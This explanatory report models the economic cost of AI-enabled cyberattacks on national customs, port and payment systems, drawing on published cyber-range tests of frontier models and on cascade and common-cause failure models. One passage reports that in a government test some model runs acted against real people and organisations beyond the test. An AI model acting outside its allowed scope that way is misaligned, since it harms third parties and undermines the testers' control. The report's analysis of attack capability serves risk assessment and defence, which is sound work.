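# Modeling cascading economic damage from AI-enabled attacks on single-point national systems

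## Single-point national systems and how their failure is costed

A single-point national system is a digital system that a large share of a country's trade, payments or public services must pass through and that has no full substitute at short notice. When an attack stops one, much of the damage falls on firms other than its operator, because they cannot ship, pay or get paid. AI models can now do part of an attacker's work, which could affect how often such systems fail and how many fail together. The cost of a failure depends mostly on the economy around the system, and economists were estimating such costs long before AI was a factor.

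If a country's customs platform stops at six in the morning, no cargo can leave the port, because every shipment needs a release from the platform. An importer with one container of grapes and one of refrigerator compressors cannot file her declarations, so both containers stay on the quay. The terminal charges her by the day for storage and for the power that keeps the grapes cold. A paper form exists, but the customs office only has the staff to process a few dozen a day, compared with the two thousand containers it normally clears.

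The factory that buys her compressors has enough in stock to last until noon tomorrow, so today it assembles as many refrigerators as usual. But its manager postpones tomorrow's delivery of cardboard, and a local box maker who has never imported anything loses an order. The grocery shop across town sells the last of its grapes by evening, but its later customers buy local apples instead, so its revenue for the day hardly changes.

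The first day's sales figures would show very little of the loss, which builds as stocks run down. Such outages can be long. Costa Rica's customs system stayed shut for two months after an attack in 2022, according to EY's *Costa Rica reopens customs information system*. Factories can also be in trouble without a complete stoppage. In November 2026, severe delays at a single container terminal in Durban were threatening South Africa's car industry, Hill and Parker (2026) reported in *South Africa’s Auto Industry Threatened By Worsening Port Delays*.

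Other systems fit the definition as well as customs platforms do:

- Terminal software, which tracks where each container stands and which crane or truck moves it next.
- An interbank settlement system, usually run by the central bank, through which banks pay one another.
- A card network, which carries the request for payment from a shop's card reader to the customer's bank and brings back the answer.
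- A government data centre that houses the systems of many ministries in one building.

In December 2026, Transnet Port Terminals, South Africa's state-owned port operator, found malicious software and isolated Navis, one of its terminal operating systems, as a precaution. That disrupted all five of its container terminals, according to eNCA's *Transnet Port Terminals declares force majeure after cybersecurity incident* (2026). The company declared force majeure, invoking contract terms that excuse a firm when events are beyond its control. An independently operated terminal in Durban that ran its own systems was not disrupted, according to Reuters' *South Africa's Transnet declares force majeure after cybersecurity incident* (2026).

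### Why countries concentrate, and what they give up

The reasons for running a national system on one platform are mostly good. One platform is usually cheaper to build and maintain than a dozen. It imposes common standards, so a trader enters data once and every agency can read it. It also gives the state better control, since a tax office that sees every declaration in one place can check them against each other. Nigeria has been moving its trade agencies, including those for product standards, food and drugs, and plant quarantine, onto a National Single Window. At a meeting about cargo held up during the move, the platform's director of operations said the aim was to end delays and make trade easier (THISDAY, *APM Terminals Rallies Stakeholders to Resolve National Single Window Cargo Clearance Bottlenecks*, 2026).

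Ports digitise for productivity too. *Maritime Port Digitization and Systemic Cyber Risk*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that this connects their networks to shipping companies, logistics firms and customs, so an intruder in one partner's system may reach the port.

What a country gives up is easiest to see in an illustration. Suppose ten regional customs systems each carry a tenth of trade, and each fails for one day a year, on different days. Merge them into one system that also fails for one day a year, and the average amount of trade stopped is exactly the same. But traders can no longer send a truck to the next region, and every firm draws on its stocks at the same moment. The average has not changed and the worst day is ten times as bad. (If the ten systems shared a supplier or a flaw, they were never as separate as they looked.)

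South Korea has had to weigh the efficiency of pooled government systems against their safety since 2025, when a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon destroyed more than 850 terabytes of data that had no backup (Jennings-Trace, 2025, *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*). According to *국정자원, '책임운영기관' 지정 10년 만에 해제…“성과·효율 대신 안전 강화* (최, 2026), the government is now ending the performance-based status of the agency that runs these systems, so that safety and continuity come before efficiency. But eight months after the fire, the interior ministry still set out to put fourteen separately run public systems at another centre under one management contract, partly for efficiency (최, 2026, *민관 협력으로 공공 클라우드 품질 높인다…대구센터 14개 시스템 통합 MSP 추진*).

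### What counts as a loss

Direct loss is the value added lost by the operator and by users whose activity stops because the system is down. Indirect loss is the value added lost by firms that do not use the system but buy from or sell to those that do. The importer's loss is direct, while the box maker's is indirect. The factory's loss is also indirect if the factory leaves all customs business to the importer.

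"Direct" and "indirect" loss have no settled meaning, and comparing studies without checking how each uses the terms leads to large errors. UNDRR's *Economic loss*, a definition from the UN's disaster risk office, limits direct loss to the destruction of physical assets, which a cyberattack may not cause at all. KPMG's *The economic impact of a systemic cyber incident to the rail network* (2025) examines a week without the railway's communications system. The study, written for the British government, counts as direct only the roughly £123 million that falls on Network Rail, the company that owns the tracks. It classes the impact on builders whose cement no longer arrives as indirect, although their work stops because the system is down.

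Value added is a firm's output minus the inputs it bought, and summed over all firms it gives GDP. Gross output is total sales, which count the same inputs several times along a supply chain. For example, an importer pays $60 abroad for a refrigerator compressor and sells it to a factory for $70. The factory, ignoring its other inputs, sells the finished refrigerator to a shop for $200, and the shop sells it for $260. Gross output is 70 + 200 + 260 = $530. Value added is 10 + 130 + 60 = $200, which is the final price less the $60 paid abroad. If the refrigerator never gets built, the country loses $200, but an estimate based on sales would put the loss at $530.

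Much of the output is only delayed. A factory can build Wednesday's refrigerators on Saturday, but spoiled grapes and missed restaurant lunches are lost for good. In 2002, a labour dispute closed the major West Coast ports for 11 days. Almost all the waiting ships docked within the next month, and the effect on the year's trade was minimal, according to *The Economic Costs of Disruptions in Container Shipments* (Arnold, Cammarata and colleagues, 2006), an analysis by the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO).

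Delay still has a cost, which the paper estimates using an earlier study of what importers pay for air freight instead of sea freight. That study found that a day saved is worth about 0.8% of the value of the goods. Suppose Los Angeles and Long Beach, then handling $210 billion of container imports a year, close for a week and need three more weeks to clear the backlog. Four weeks of cargo, about $16 billion, then arrive late by 3.5 days on average. The cost is $16 billion × 3.5 × 0.008, or roughly $450 million, which is $65 million for each day of closure. This estimate implicitly assumes that the ports have enough spare capacity to work a third faster than normal, since they must clear one week's backlog in three weeks while handling new cargo.

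One firm's loss may be partly another's gain, and only the difference is a national loss. When a grape importer loses a sale, for example, an apple grower may gain one. Arnold and colleagues give the example of electric lighting and wiring equipment, of which about $25 million a day came in through the two ports. Diverting some traffic to other ports would cut the shortfall to $16 million. Domestic producers would make $8 million more and stocks would supply $2 million, leaving the country short by $6 million a day. Ignoring these adjustments would overstate the harm to builders more than fourfold.

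A model that includes compensation should avoid counting the same loss twice. Network Rail must reimburse train operators for lost revenue, so KPMG records that loss under Network Rail and sets the operators' own loss at zero.

### One outage, several headline figures

An invented economy, used in all the worked examples, shows the effect of these choices. Its GDP is $100 billion a year, or about $274 million a day, and $80 million of imports pass through its customs platform daily. The platform stops for five days. Importing firms miss $150 million of sales, and the firms they trade with miss another $90 million. Value added is 40% of sales. Firms recover two-thirds of the missing value added within a month, and domestic competitors pick up a quarter of the rest.

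| What the figure counts | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Imports held up | 5 × $80m | $400m |
| Gross output missed | $150m + $90m | $240m |
| Value added missed during the outage | 40% of $240m | $96m |
| Value added lost for good by the affected firms | one-third of $96m | $32m |
| National loss | three-quarters of $32m | $24m |

All five figures are correct, and the largest is nearly seventeen times the smallest. Only the last measures how much poorer the outage left the country, and it still excludes the overtime and storage bills.

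Published estimates vary in the same way. In 2004, about $500 million of container imports entered the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach each day. One of the 55 papers that Al Kazimi and Mackenzie reviewed in *The Economic Costs of Natural Disasters, Terrorist Attacks, and Other Calamities* estimates that a ten-day shutdown of both ports would reduce output by $770 million to $1.3 billion a day. Arnold and colleagues estimate that a one-week closure would reduce GDP by $65 million to $150 million a day.

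A widely cited consultants' estimate put the cost of a ten-day closure of all the West Coast ports at $1.9 billion a day. According to one critique, the estimate measured business revenues, including money importers would have paid to foreign suppliers. In the consultants' study, revenues were 8.2 times wages, while in the whole economy GDP was 2.0 times wages. Scaling the estimate by 2.0/8.2 reduced it to about $470 million a day, before any allowance for rerouting or substitution.

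The low CBO range also calls for some caution, because CBO had no data on which manufacturers relied on just-in-time deliveries. CBO argued that this mattered little because almost two-thirds of the containerised goods arriving at the two ports were finished goods. That argument would not hold for a country that imports mainly parts for its factories.

Newer estimates are no more uniform. For the 2024 US dockworkers' strike, Transport Topics' *Businesses Weigh Fallout From Dockworkers Strike* reported a Bloomberg Economics estimate of up to $3 billion in lost GDP a day, while SupplyChainBrain's *Port Strike Set to Hit U.S. Economy Hard in Coming Days* gave J.P. Morgan's figure as up to $5 billion. The Bloomberg analysts added that a week's strike could take 0.3 percentage points off annualised GDP. If they meant one quarter's growth at an annual rate, the week's loss would be a little over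 $5 billion, about a quarter of the total from seven days at $3 billion a day.

Totals can also combine different kinds of cost. KPMG's total of £1.8 billion for the week without rail communications includes Network Rail's costs, £281 million for passengers' lost time, and up to £1.4 billion of lost value added. Passengers' lost time is a real cost but isn't part of GDP. The lost value added alone is about 2.8% of a week's GDP, and KPMG notes that it would be lower if builders found other supplies. CSIS repeats a scenario in which malware shuts 15 Asian ports at a cost of $110 billion, but the regional losses it lists add up to only about $28 billion, and it doesn't explain the gap.

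### The chain of estimation

Costing one outage answers half the question. A government deciding what to spend on protection also needs to know how often to expect one, and how many systems will stop together. The whole chain fits in one product:

expected loss per year = r × n × s × d × m × Y

Here r is the number of successful attacks per year, n the number of single-point systems that each attack stops, d the duration in days, and Y a normal day's GDP. The share of activity stopped, s, is the fraction of Y that each stopped system's operator and users lose, excluding anything made up later or elsewhere in the country. The last factor, m, is total loss divided by direct loss, and it measures how much the damage spreads to others. A value of 1 means no spread, and 1.6 means 60 cents of indirect loss for every dollar of direct loss. Estimates of m usually come from input-output models, which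 trace a disruption through a table of what each industry buys from every other.

In the customs example, the direct loss after catching up and shifting is about 1.1% of daily GDP, and m is 240/150 = 1.6. One outage therefore costs 0.011 × 5 × 1.6 × $274 million, or $24 million, as before. If such an attack succeeds once in ten years and stops one system, the expected loss is $2.4 million a year.

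The evidence for these factors is very uneven. Trade statistics give a decent idea of s, and past outages give a decent idea of d. There is often no numerical estimate of r. KPMG's study, for example, estimates the cost of its rail scenario to the nearest £100,000 but describes its likelihood within two years as "low". The same study says that low cost and ease of replication distinguish cyberattacks from physical ones. In the formula, those properties would raise r and n, which have the least evidence.

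Multiplying averages is also safe only when the factors are unrelated, and here the length of an outage and its daily cost are related. Arnold and colleagues expect the daily cost of a port closure to rise after the first few days, as stocks run out and affordable air freight fills up, and to fall again over months as firms adapt. Suppose that in the invented economy nine outages in ten last 2 days and stop 0.5% of activity, while the tenth lasts 32 days and stops 3%. The average duration is 5 days and the average share is 0.75%, and multiplying them gives a direct loss of about $10 million per outage. Costing each outage separately and then averaging gives $29 million. The long outage costs $263 million, nine-tenths of the total loss from all ten.

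## What AI changes about the number, speed and scale of attacks

AI mainly affects two factors in the loss formula: r, the number of successful attacks per year, and n, the number of single-point systems each attack stops. It does not change the share of activity stopped, the spread to other firms or the size of the economy, because an outage costs the same whether a person or a model caused it. Outages could become longer or shorter, since models can help attackers do more thorough damage but can also help engineers rebuild. There is little evidence on which effect is larger.

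The rate r depends on how many groups are able and willing to attack, how often each tries, and what share of attempts succeed. Suppose twenty groups could attack the customs platform in the invented economy, each tries once every two years, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. That gives 20 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.1 successes a year. At $24 million per outage, the expected loss is $2.4 million a year, as before. If AI lets five times as many groups try, with the same rate of success, the expected loss rises to $12 million a year. But the newcomers may be less skilled, and the operator may use AI to fix the platform's weaknesses. If these changes reduce the success rate to one attempt in 250, the expected loss is $4.8 million a year.

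### Success per attempt

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published much of the evidence on how often an attempt succeeds. Its tests include 96 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), gives the pass rates on the expert tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, passed 68.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% a few weeks later.

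AISI also measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly a sixfold increase each year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview then completed all six of the suite's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, so the suite could no longer measure the model's limit.

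AISI's longer tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI allows each run up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Results were still improving at that limit, especially for recent models. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends.

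In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which took five months to build. It has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Limit or median cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 100 million tokens |
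| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 100 million tokens |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

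Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that several conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was small and had automated protection but no security team, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An alert team would have a fair chance of noticing an intruder in fifteen hours, but perhaps not in five. But AISI thought a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

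Tests on real products also show a large gain, except on the hardest challenges. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on challenges involving real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, which Irregular calls elite.

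The evidence is thinnest for industrial machinery such as cranes and power plants. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system, and the 3 successes in 10 came with no one defending it. Customs platforms and settlement systems probably have more in common with the office networks in the other ranges. But the ranges don't reproduce well the staff who watch these systems, their old software or their links to many outside organisations. Some of these differences would hinder an attacker and others would help.

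### The number of capable attackers

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens. At mid-2026 prices, those tokens would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much with other frontier models, and $50 to $100 with the cheapest models.

In AISI's tests, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. BIS's estimate for a later Opus model is more than ten times AISI's cost for Opus. A likely reason for AISI's lower cost is that a model working for hours processes the same text many times, and providers charge far less for repeated text.

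Price per run also differs from price per success. DeepSeek's $1.19 run stalled well short of the end. A model that finishes one attempt in ten needs an average of ten runs for one success.

For comparison, 20 hours of an expert's time would cost $2,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Mythos Preview would be more expensive than the expert at BIS's prices, while Opus would cost about a twentieth as much as the expert at AISI's prices. But even $10,000 is little for a state or an established criminal group, and hiring more experts is harder than buying more tokens. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, says skilled labour has been the main constraint on the volume of attacks. If that is right, AI's largest effect may be to increase the number of groups able to attempt them.

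Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, partly determine how fast that number grows. Their developers cannot monitor or recall them, and users can remove their safeguards. AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights. According to TechInformed, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the leading US models averaged 28.5. But The Decoder reported that it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

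OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the lag AISI measured between frontier and open-weight models holds, an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that this lag does not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in frontier models' abilities.

Attackers need a motive as well as ability. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but thinks it unlikely to change their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). If so, cheap models would mostly add attackers who already had the motive but lacked the skill. Many of them want money, and some may prefer a smaller victim that pays quietly to a customs platform whose failure makes the national news.

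### The time defenders have

When researchers find a flaw in widely used software, they usually tell its maker privately and allow time for a fix, often as long as 90 days for a serious flaw. Even after the flaw became public, skilled people used to need a long time to turn it into a working attack on a particular organisation. Operators used that delay to test and install the fix.

In *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, argues that this delay has shrunk from weeks to hours. It reasons that frontier models can now do all of that work in well under a day. The board acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited, so its argument rests mainly on what testers and developers have done with the models.

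If attackers can exploit flaws a few weeks sooner, a system can be exposed for months each year. Suppose the customs platform's operator needs 14 days to test and install a fix, and ten critical flaws a year affect its software. If attackers need 21 days to exploit a flaw, the operator always finishes first. If they need one day, each flaw leaves the platform exposed for 13 days, or 130 days a year if the periods don't overlap. Cutting the time to test and install a fix to 7 days would reduce the exposure to 60 days a year.

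But less testing means more faulty fixes. ESRB gives the example of July 2024, when a failed update from the security company CrowdStrike caused outages that cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5 billion or more. AI could therefore cause more outages even if no attack succeeds. An estimate of r based only on attacks would leave out these outages, as well as shutdowns that operators choose, such as Transnet's isolation of its terminal software.

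Aldasoro and colleagues found that reports of critical vulnerabilities, those scoring at least 9 out of 10 for severity, are also rising. They averaged about 7 a day in 2018–21, 10 a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. In the illustration, doubling the number of flaws doubles the exposure if attackers are faster than the operator, but only adds to the operator's work if the operator is faster.

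However, the increase is a poor measure of danger. Aldasoro and colleagues caution that the count also grows as the software industry expands and more people look for flaws, many of them defenders.

Defenders have made large gains with the same tools. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos Preview, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the world's computing, received more than a thousand fixes in October 2026. If the supply of old flaws is limited, this work should eventually make attacks harder. The ESRB expects attackers to have the advantage at first, but defenders to gain more in the long run.

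A national customs platform may be slow to benefit from these gains. Firefox has engineers who can repair it and a routine way to send the repair to its users. A government platform may depend on a slow supplier or on software too old to repair easily, and it cannot shut down for every update without stopping the country's trade. BIS also points out that defence takes more resources than attack, because a defender has to protect every system all the time and an attacker needs only one way in.

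### Attacks and accidents so far

Until the autumn of 2026, attacks had not risen in step with the models' abilities. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates in September, but attacks had not risen comparably. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

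The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The tools did make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. For the estimate, this is evidence of more attempts and of more success against organisations that neglect basic security, but not yet of more success against well-defended systems.

There appears to be no public case of an AI-enabled attack stopping a port, a customs platform or a payment system. This is weak reassurance, because attackers do not report which tools they used and investigators may be unable to tell. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts that AI-powered attacks will reach British critical infrastructure within two years.

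Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also entered real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly using basic methods, although nobody meant them to.

AISI ran one security challenge 122 times and found that in 10 runs a model had acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it and found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

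The 8% rate comes from a single test and shouldn't be applied to ordinary use. But these incidents are a source of outages that a count of hostile groups leaves out. How often they happen depends on how many capable models people run and how well people contain them. The threat of retaliation, which may restrain a government, doesn't prevent accidents.

### Many targets or one

Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, expects a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry. He told Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that it would make no sense to use up the best offensive resources on everything at once. His argument assumes these resources are scarce, but a model that can attack a network for $168 makes at least some of them less scarce. Attacking many networks together is a different task, and GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* treats it as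 the main obstacle to a catastrophic attack on the grid.

GovAI, a research organisation, estimated that causing $100 billion of damage through the American grid would require about 100 million people to lose power for roughly a week. That implies damage of $143 per person per day. US GDP is roughly $31 trillion a year, or about $250 per person per day, so the estimate is equivalent to losing nearly three-fifths of normal output wherever the power is out. Because damage from a blackout cannot greatly exceed the normal output of the affected area, only a very large or very long blackout can reach $100 billion.

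The scenario amounts to 700 million person-days without power, which GovAI puts at about 10,000 times the size of any grid cyberattack on record. That would make the largest recorded attack about 70,000 person-days, equivalent to a six-hour blackout in a city of 280,000.

GovAI examined two ways of causing such a blackout and found no single technical step that would be the bottleneck in either. The limiting factor was the ability to combine different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. If an attacker needs 50 separate attacks to succeed and each has a 90% chance, the chance that all succeed is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰), compared with 59% for five attacks. A real attacker could narrow this difference by aiming at more targets than necessary, but would also have to spend a week stopping engineers from restoring power. AISI's ranges each contain one network, so good results on them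 are not evidence that a model could manage such a campaign.

This helps explain why GovAI considers $10 billion in damage qualitatively easier to cause. At the same damage per person, attackers would have to cut power to 10 million people for a week, which would probably take far fewer simultaneous attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes an even smaller scenario, in which about 1 million customers lose power. Assuming 2.5 people per customer, a week-long outage of that size would cost about $2.5 billion at GovAI's implied rate.

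GovAI also doubts that AI would make the $100 billion attack much more likely. The most capable states may already be able to carry it out, but fear of retaliation restrains them outside active conflict. A model that enabled less skilled groups to do it would probably create other, more serious dangers first. GovAI therefore suggests that damage of around $10 billion may be a more useful threshold for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards.

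These conclusions depend on the grid being large and having many separate parts. A country whose trade passes through one customs platform lacks that protection, because an attacker needs only one target. Thresholds in dollars also obscure how much a small economy can lose. The $100 billion scenario is about 0.3% of US GDP, and the same share of the invented economy's GDP is roughly $300 million. The 32-day customs outage described earlier causes $263 million of direct loss, or about $420 million in total if each dollar of direct loss brings another 60 cents of indirect loss. With indirect loss included, that outage does more damage in proportion to GDP than a week without power for 100 million Americans. An attacker who also wanted to stop the port and the payment system would face GovAI's coordination problem again, unless the systems shared a supplier, a building or a flaw.

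## Why separate systems fail together

Separate systems can fail together because one depends on another. If the telephone network fails, a customs platform that depends on it fails too, and so does the port that relies on customs releases. This sequence is called a cascade. Systems can also fail together because they share a component, supplier, site or flaw, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If the customs platform and the central bank's settlement system run the same faulty security program, both can crash at the same time even though neither depends on the other.

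A cascade and a shared faulty program both raise n, the number of single-point systems that each attack stops, but they need different remedies. A second telephone supplier would keep the customs platform running through the cascade, while a second copy of the platform would not help if it ran the same faulty program.

### When one system needs another

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues built a simple model of this mutual dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009).

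The model has two large networks, A and B. Within each network, links join the nodes at random. Each node also has one partner in the other network, and neither partner works without the other. To work, a node must also belong to the largest connected group in its own network, because smaller groups count as failed. The cascade then runs as follows:

1. A random share of A's nodes fails, and their partners in B fail with them.
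2. These losses break A into pieces. Every node outside A's largest piece fails, along with its partner.
3. B has now lost more nodes. Its links follow a different pattern from A's, so it breaks in different places, and the nodes it cuts off take their partners in A with them.
4. A breaks up further, and the rounds alternate until one of them causes no new failures.

If nodes have an average of a links, the two interdependent networks survive only if the share of nodes left after the initial failure is above 2.4554/a. For a single network, the threshold is 1/a. With four links per node, a single network can lose almost 75% of its nodes before it falls apart, while the interdependent pair can lose only about 38.6%. The table applies the model's equations to networks with four links per node.

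| Nodes that fail at first | Still working, one network alone | Still working, each of two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | none |

As the initial failure grows, a single network shrinks gradually, but interdependent networks collapse abruptly. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) also emphasises this contrast. Scaling up the cost of a moderate outage can therefore badly understate the cost of a slightly larger one.

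The collapse can also appear to be stopping partway through. When 40% of the nodes fail at first, the share still working falls from 60% to 53%, 43% and 39% in the first three rounds. Between the fifth and tenth rounds, it falls by less than two percentage points a round. Then the decline speeds up, and no nodes are working after the fifteenth round.

Hubs, the few nodes with very many links, make interdependent networks more fragile. A single network with hubs withstands random failures well, because a random failure seldom hits a hub. But when two networks depend on each other, a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other. That node is likely to fail early, and the hub then fails too. In simulations by Buldyrev and colleagues, interdependent networks with the same average number of links per node collapsed sooner when the links were spread less evenly.

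Real infrastructure differs from the model in ways that mostly make it sturdier. The model leaves out repair, but engineers can restore nodes between rounds, and a cascade that takes fifteen rounds gives them time to do so. The model also leaves out backup power, so a telephone exchange with eight hours of battery would fail at once in the model but survive a six-hour blackout in practice. A small area cut off from the national grid may also still run on its own generators.

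Dependence is also usually partial. A follow-up of the same name, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), covers networks in which only some nodes need a partner. If half the nodes in each network needed one, initially losing 40% of A would leave about 51% of A and 72% of B working, instead of nothing.

The model understates the danger to a country with a single-point system in one respect. Each node has only one partner, so losing any one node hardly matters. A customs platform is a partner to thousands of firms, and its failure stops them all without any threshold having to be crossed first. The model's percentages therefore don't predict how much of a country would stop. The model is more useful for showing that mutual dependence can turn a gradual decline into a sudden one.

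### When systems share a component

Redundancy means keeping spare capacity so that a function continues when its main system fails. Suppose a country keeps two copies of its customs platform, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1% × 1%, or 0.01%.

Now suppose a tenth of each copy's failures come from a cause that stops both. Reliability engineers call this share β (beta). If Q is each copy's probability of failure, then:

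probability that both fail = [(1 − β) × Q]² + β × Q

With β at 0.1, that is (0.9 × 1%)² + 0.1 × 1%, or 0.0081% + 0.1%, which is about 0.11%. The country should expect to lose both copies about once in 925 years instead of once in 10,000. Nearly all the risk comes from the shared cause, so a third copy would reduce the risk only to 0.10%, while halving β would reduce it to 0.06%.

The comparison still understates the effect of shared causes, because two independent failures in the same year rarely overlap. If each failure lasts five days, only about one pair in 37 would overlap, so the probability of independent copies being down together is roughly 0.0003% a year. A shared cause stops both copies at once, so its probability stays at 0.1%. It therefore makes a joint outage more than 300 times as likely, rather than 11 times.

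Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the method to K.N. Fleming in 1975. The hard part is choosing β, for which they describe a checklist in an industrial safety standard. The checklist gives values between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the equipment, but they report criticism that its scores seem somewhat arbitrary. A handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, presents the formula as a simplification that can be useful when data are scarce. The formula assumes that a shared cause always stops every copy, and analysts with more data use models that allow some copies to survive.

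Even equipment of different designs can share a part. In 1998, electric motor-driven and turbine-driven auxiliary pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant both failed because of their packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft. The NRC handbook advises against modelling such shared parts explicitly because data on them are scarce, but notes that leaving them out may understate the risk.

Values for sensors and valves may also be a poor guide to software. Copies of a program will usually fail in the same way when they receive the same faulty input, whereas pumps of the same design wear out at different times.

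### Why attackers are worse than accidents

An accident hits a shared component only by chance, whereas an attacker can look for one. Suppose each copy of the customs platform has nine flaws of its own and one that both copies share. An accident that sets off one of a copy's ten flaws at random stops both copies one time in ten. An attacker who has found all the flaws and wants both copies down will use the shared one every time. For that attacker β, the share of failures that stop both copies, is 1, even if the estimate from decades of accident records is 0.1.

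A few such attackers can raise the probability of losing both copies. Suppose accidents cause four-fifths of each copy's failures, with β at 0.1, and attacks cause the other fifth, with β at 0.9. The annual probability of losing both copies is then 0.27%, compared with 0.11% if accidents caused every failure. Attacks account for two-thirds of these joint failures.

Attackers can also make two systems with nothing in common fail together, because they can choose when to attack. If they find a separate flaw in each, they can exploit both in the same hour, while accidents almost never coincide that way.

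A flaw in a shared component won't always make separate systems fail together. Attackers often don't know which components their targets share, and many only want money from one victim. A shared flaw also needs only one repair, if the component's maker finds it before attackers do. AI that finds flaws faster could help either side.

### The Rogers outage, July 2022

On 8 July 2022, Canada's debit cards stopped working because of a mistake at Rogers, a telephone company. Rogers was upgrading the core of its network, the routers that carried both its mobile and fixed-line traffic. At 4:43 a.m., its staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core. Within two minutes the core was failing under the load, according to *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review by Xona Partners for Canada's telecoms regulator. More than 12 million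 customers lost service, and the outage lasted about 26 hours.

Interac, which runs the national debit network, normally handled nearly 25 million transactions on a day like that. It had paid for separate, redundant circuits for its debit and e-Transfer services, but the circuits were vulnerable to the same failure in Rogers' core (Interac (2023)). Counting circuits would have underestimated the risk, because β was close to 1 for a failure in the core. The e-Transfer outage lasted 24 hours and 39 minutes, according to a notice from Central 1's *Alert!* page.

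The same failure weakened the fallback, the simpler method people use while the main system is down. Many shops accepted only cash, or cash and credit cards, but CashEssentials (2022) reported that the Royal Bank of Canada's cash machines had also gone offline.

Rogers' repair work came closest to the mutual dependence in the network model, because its engineers needed the network to repair it. They lost remote access to the routers, and most also lost phone and home internet service. The company began sending rival carriers' SIM cards to its remote sites almost five hours into the outage. Finding the cause took about 14 hours, more than half of the outage. Rogers then let phones back on gradually, because it had learned from an outage in April 2021 that millions of phones reconnecting at once could have overloaded the network again.

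Before the outage, Rogers had initially rated its seven-phase upgrade as high-risk. After the early phases went well, its risk algorithm rated the sixth as low-risk, so staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory. Xona Partners considers this a departure from industry norms, although it found no flaw in the network's basic design. Many large carriers run mobile and fixed-line traffic through one core because it is cheaper.

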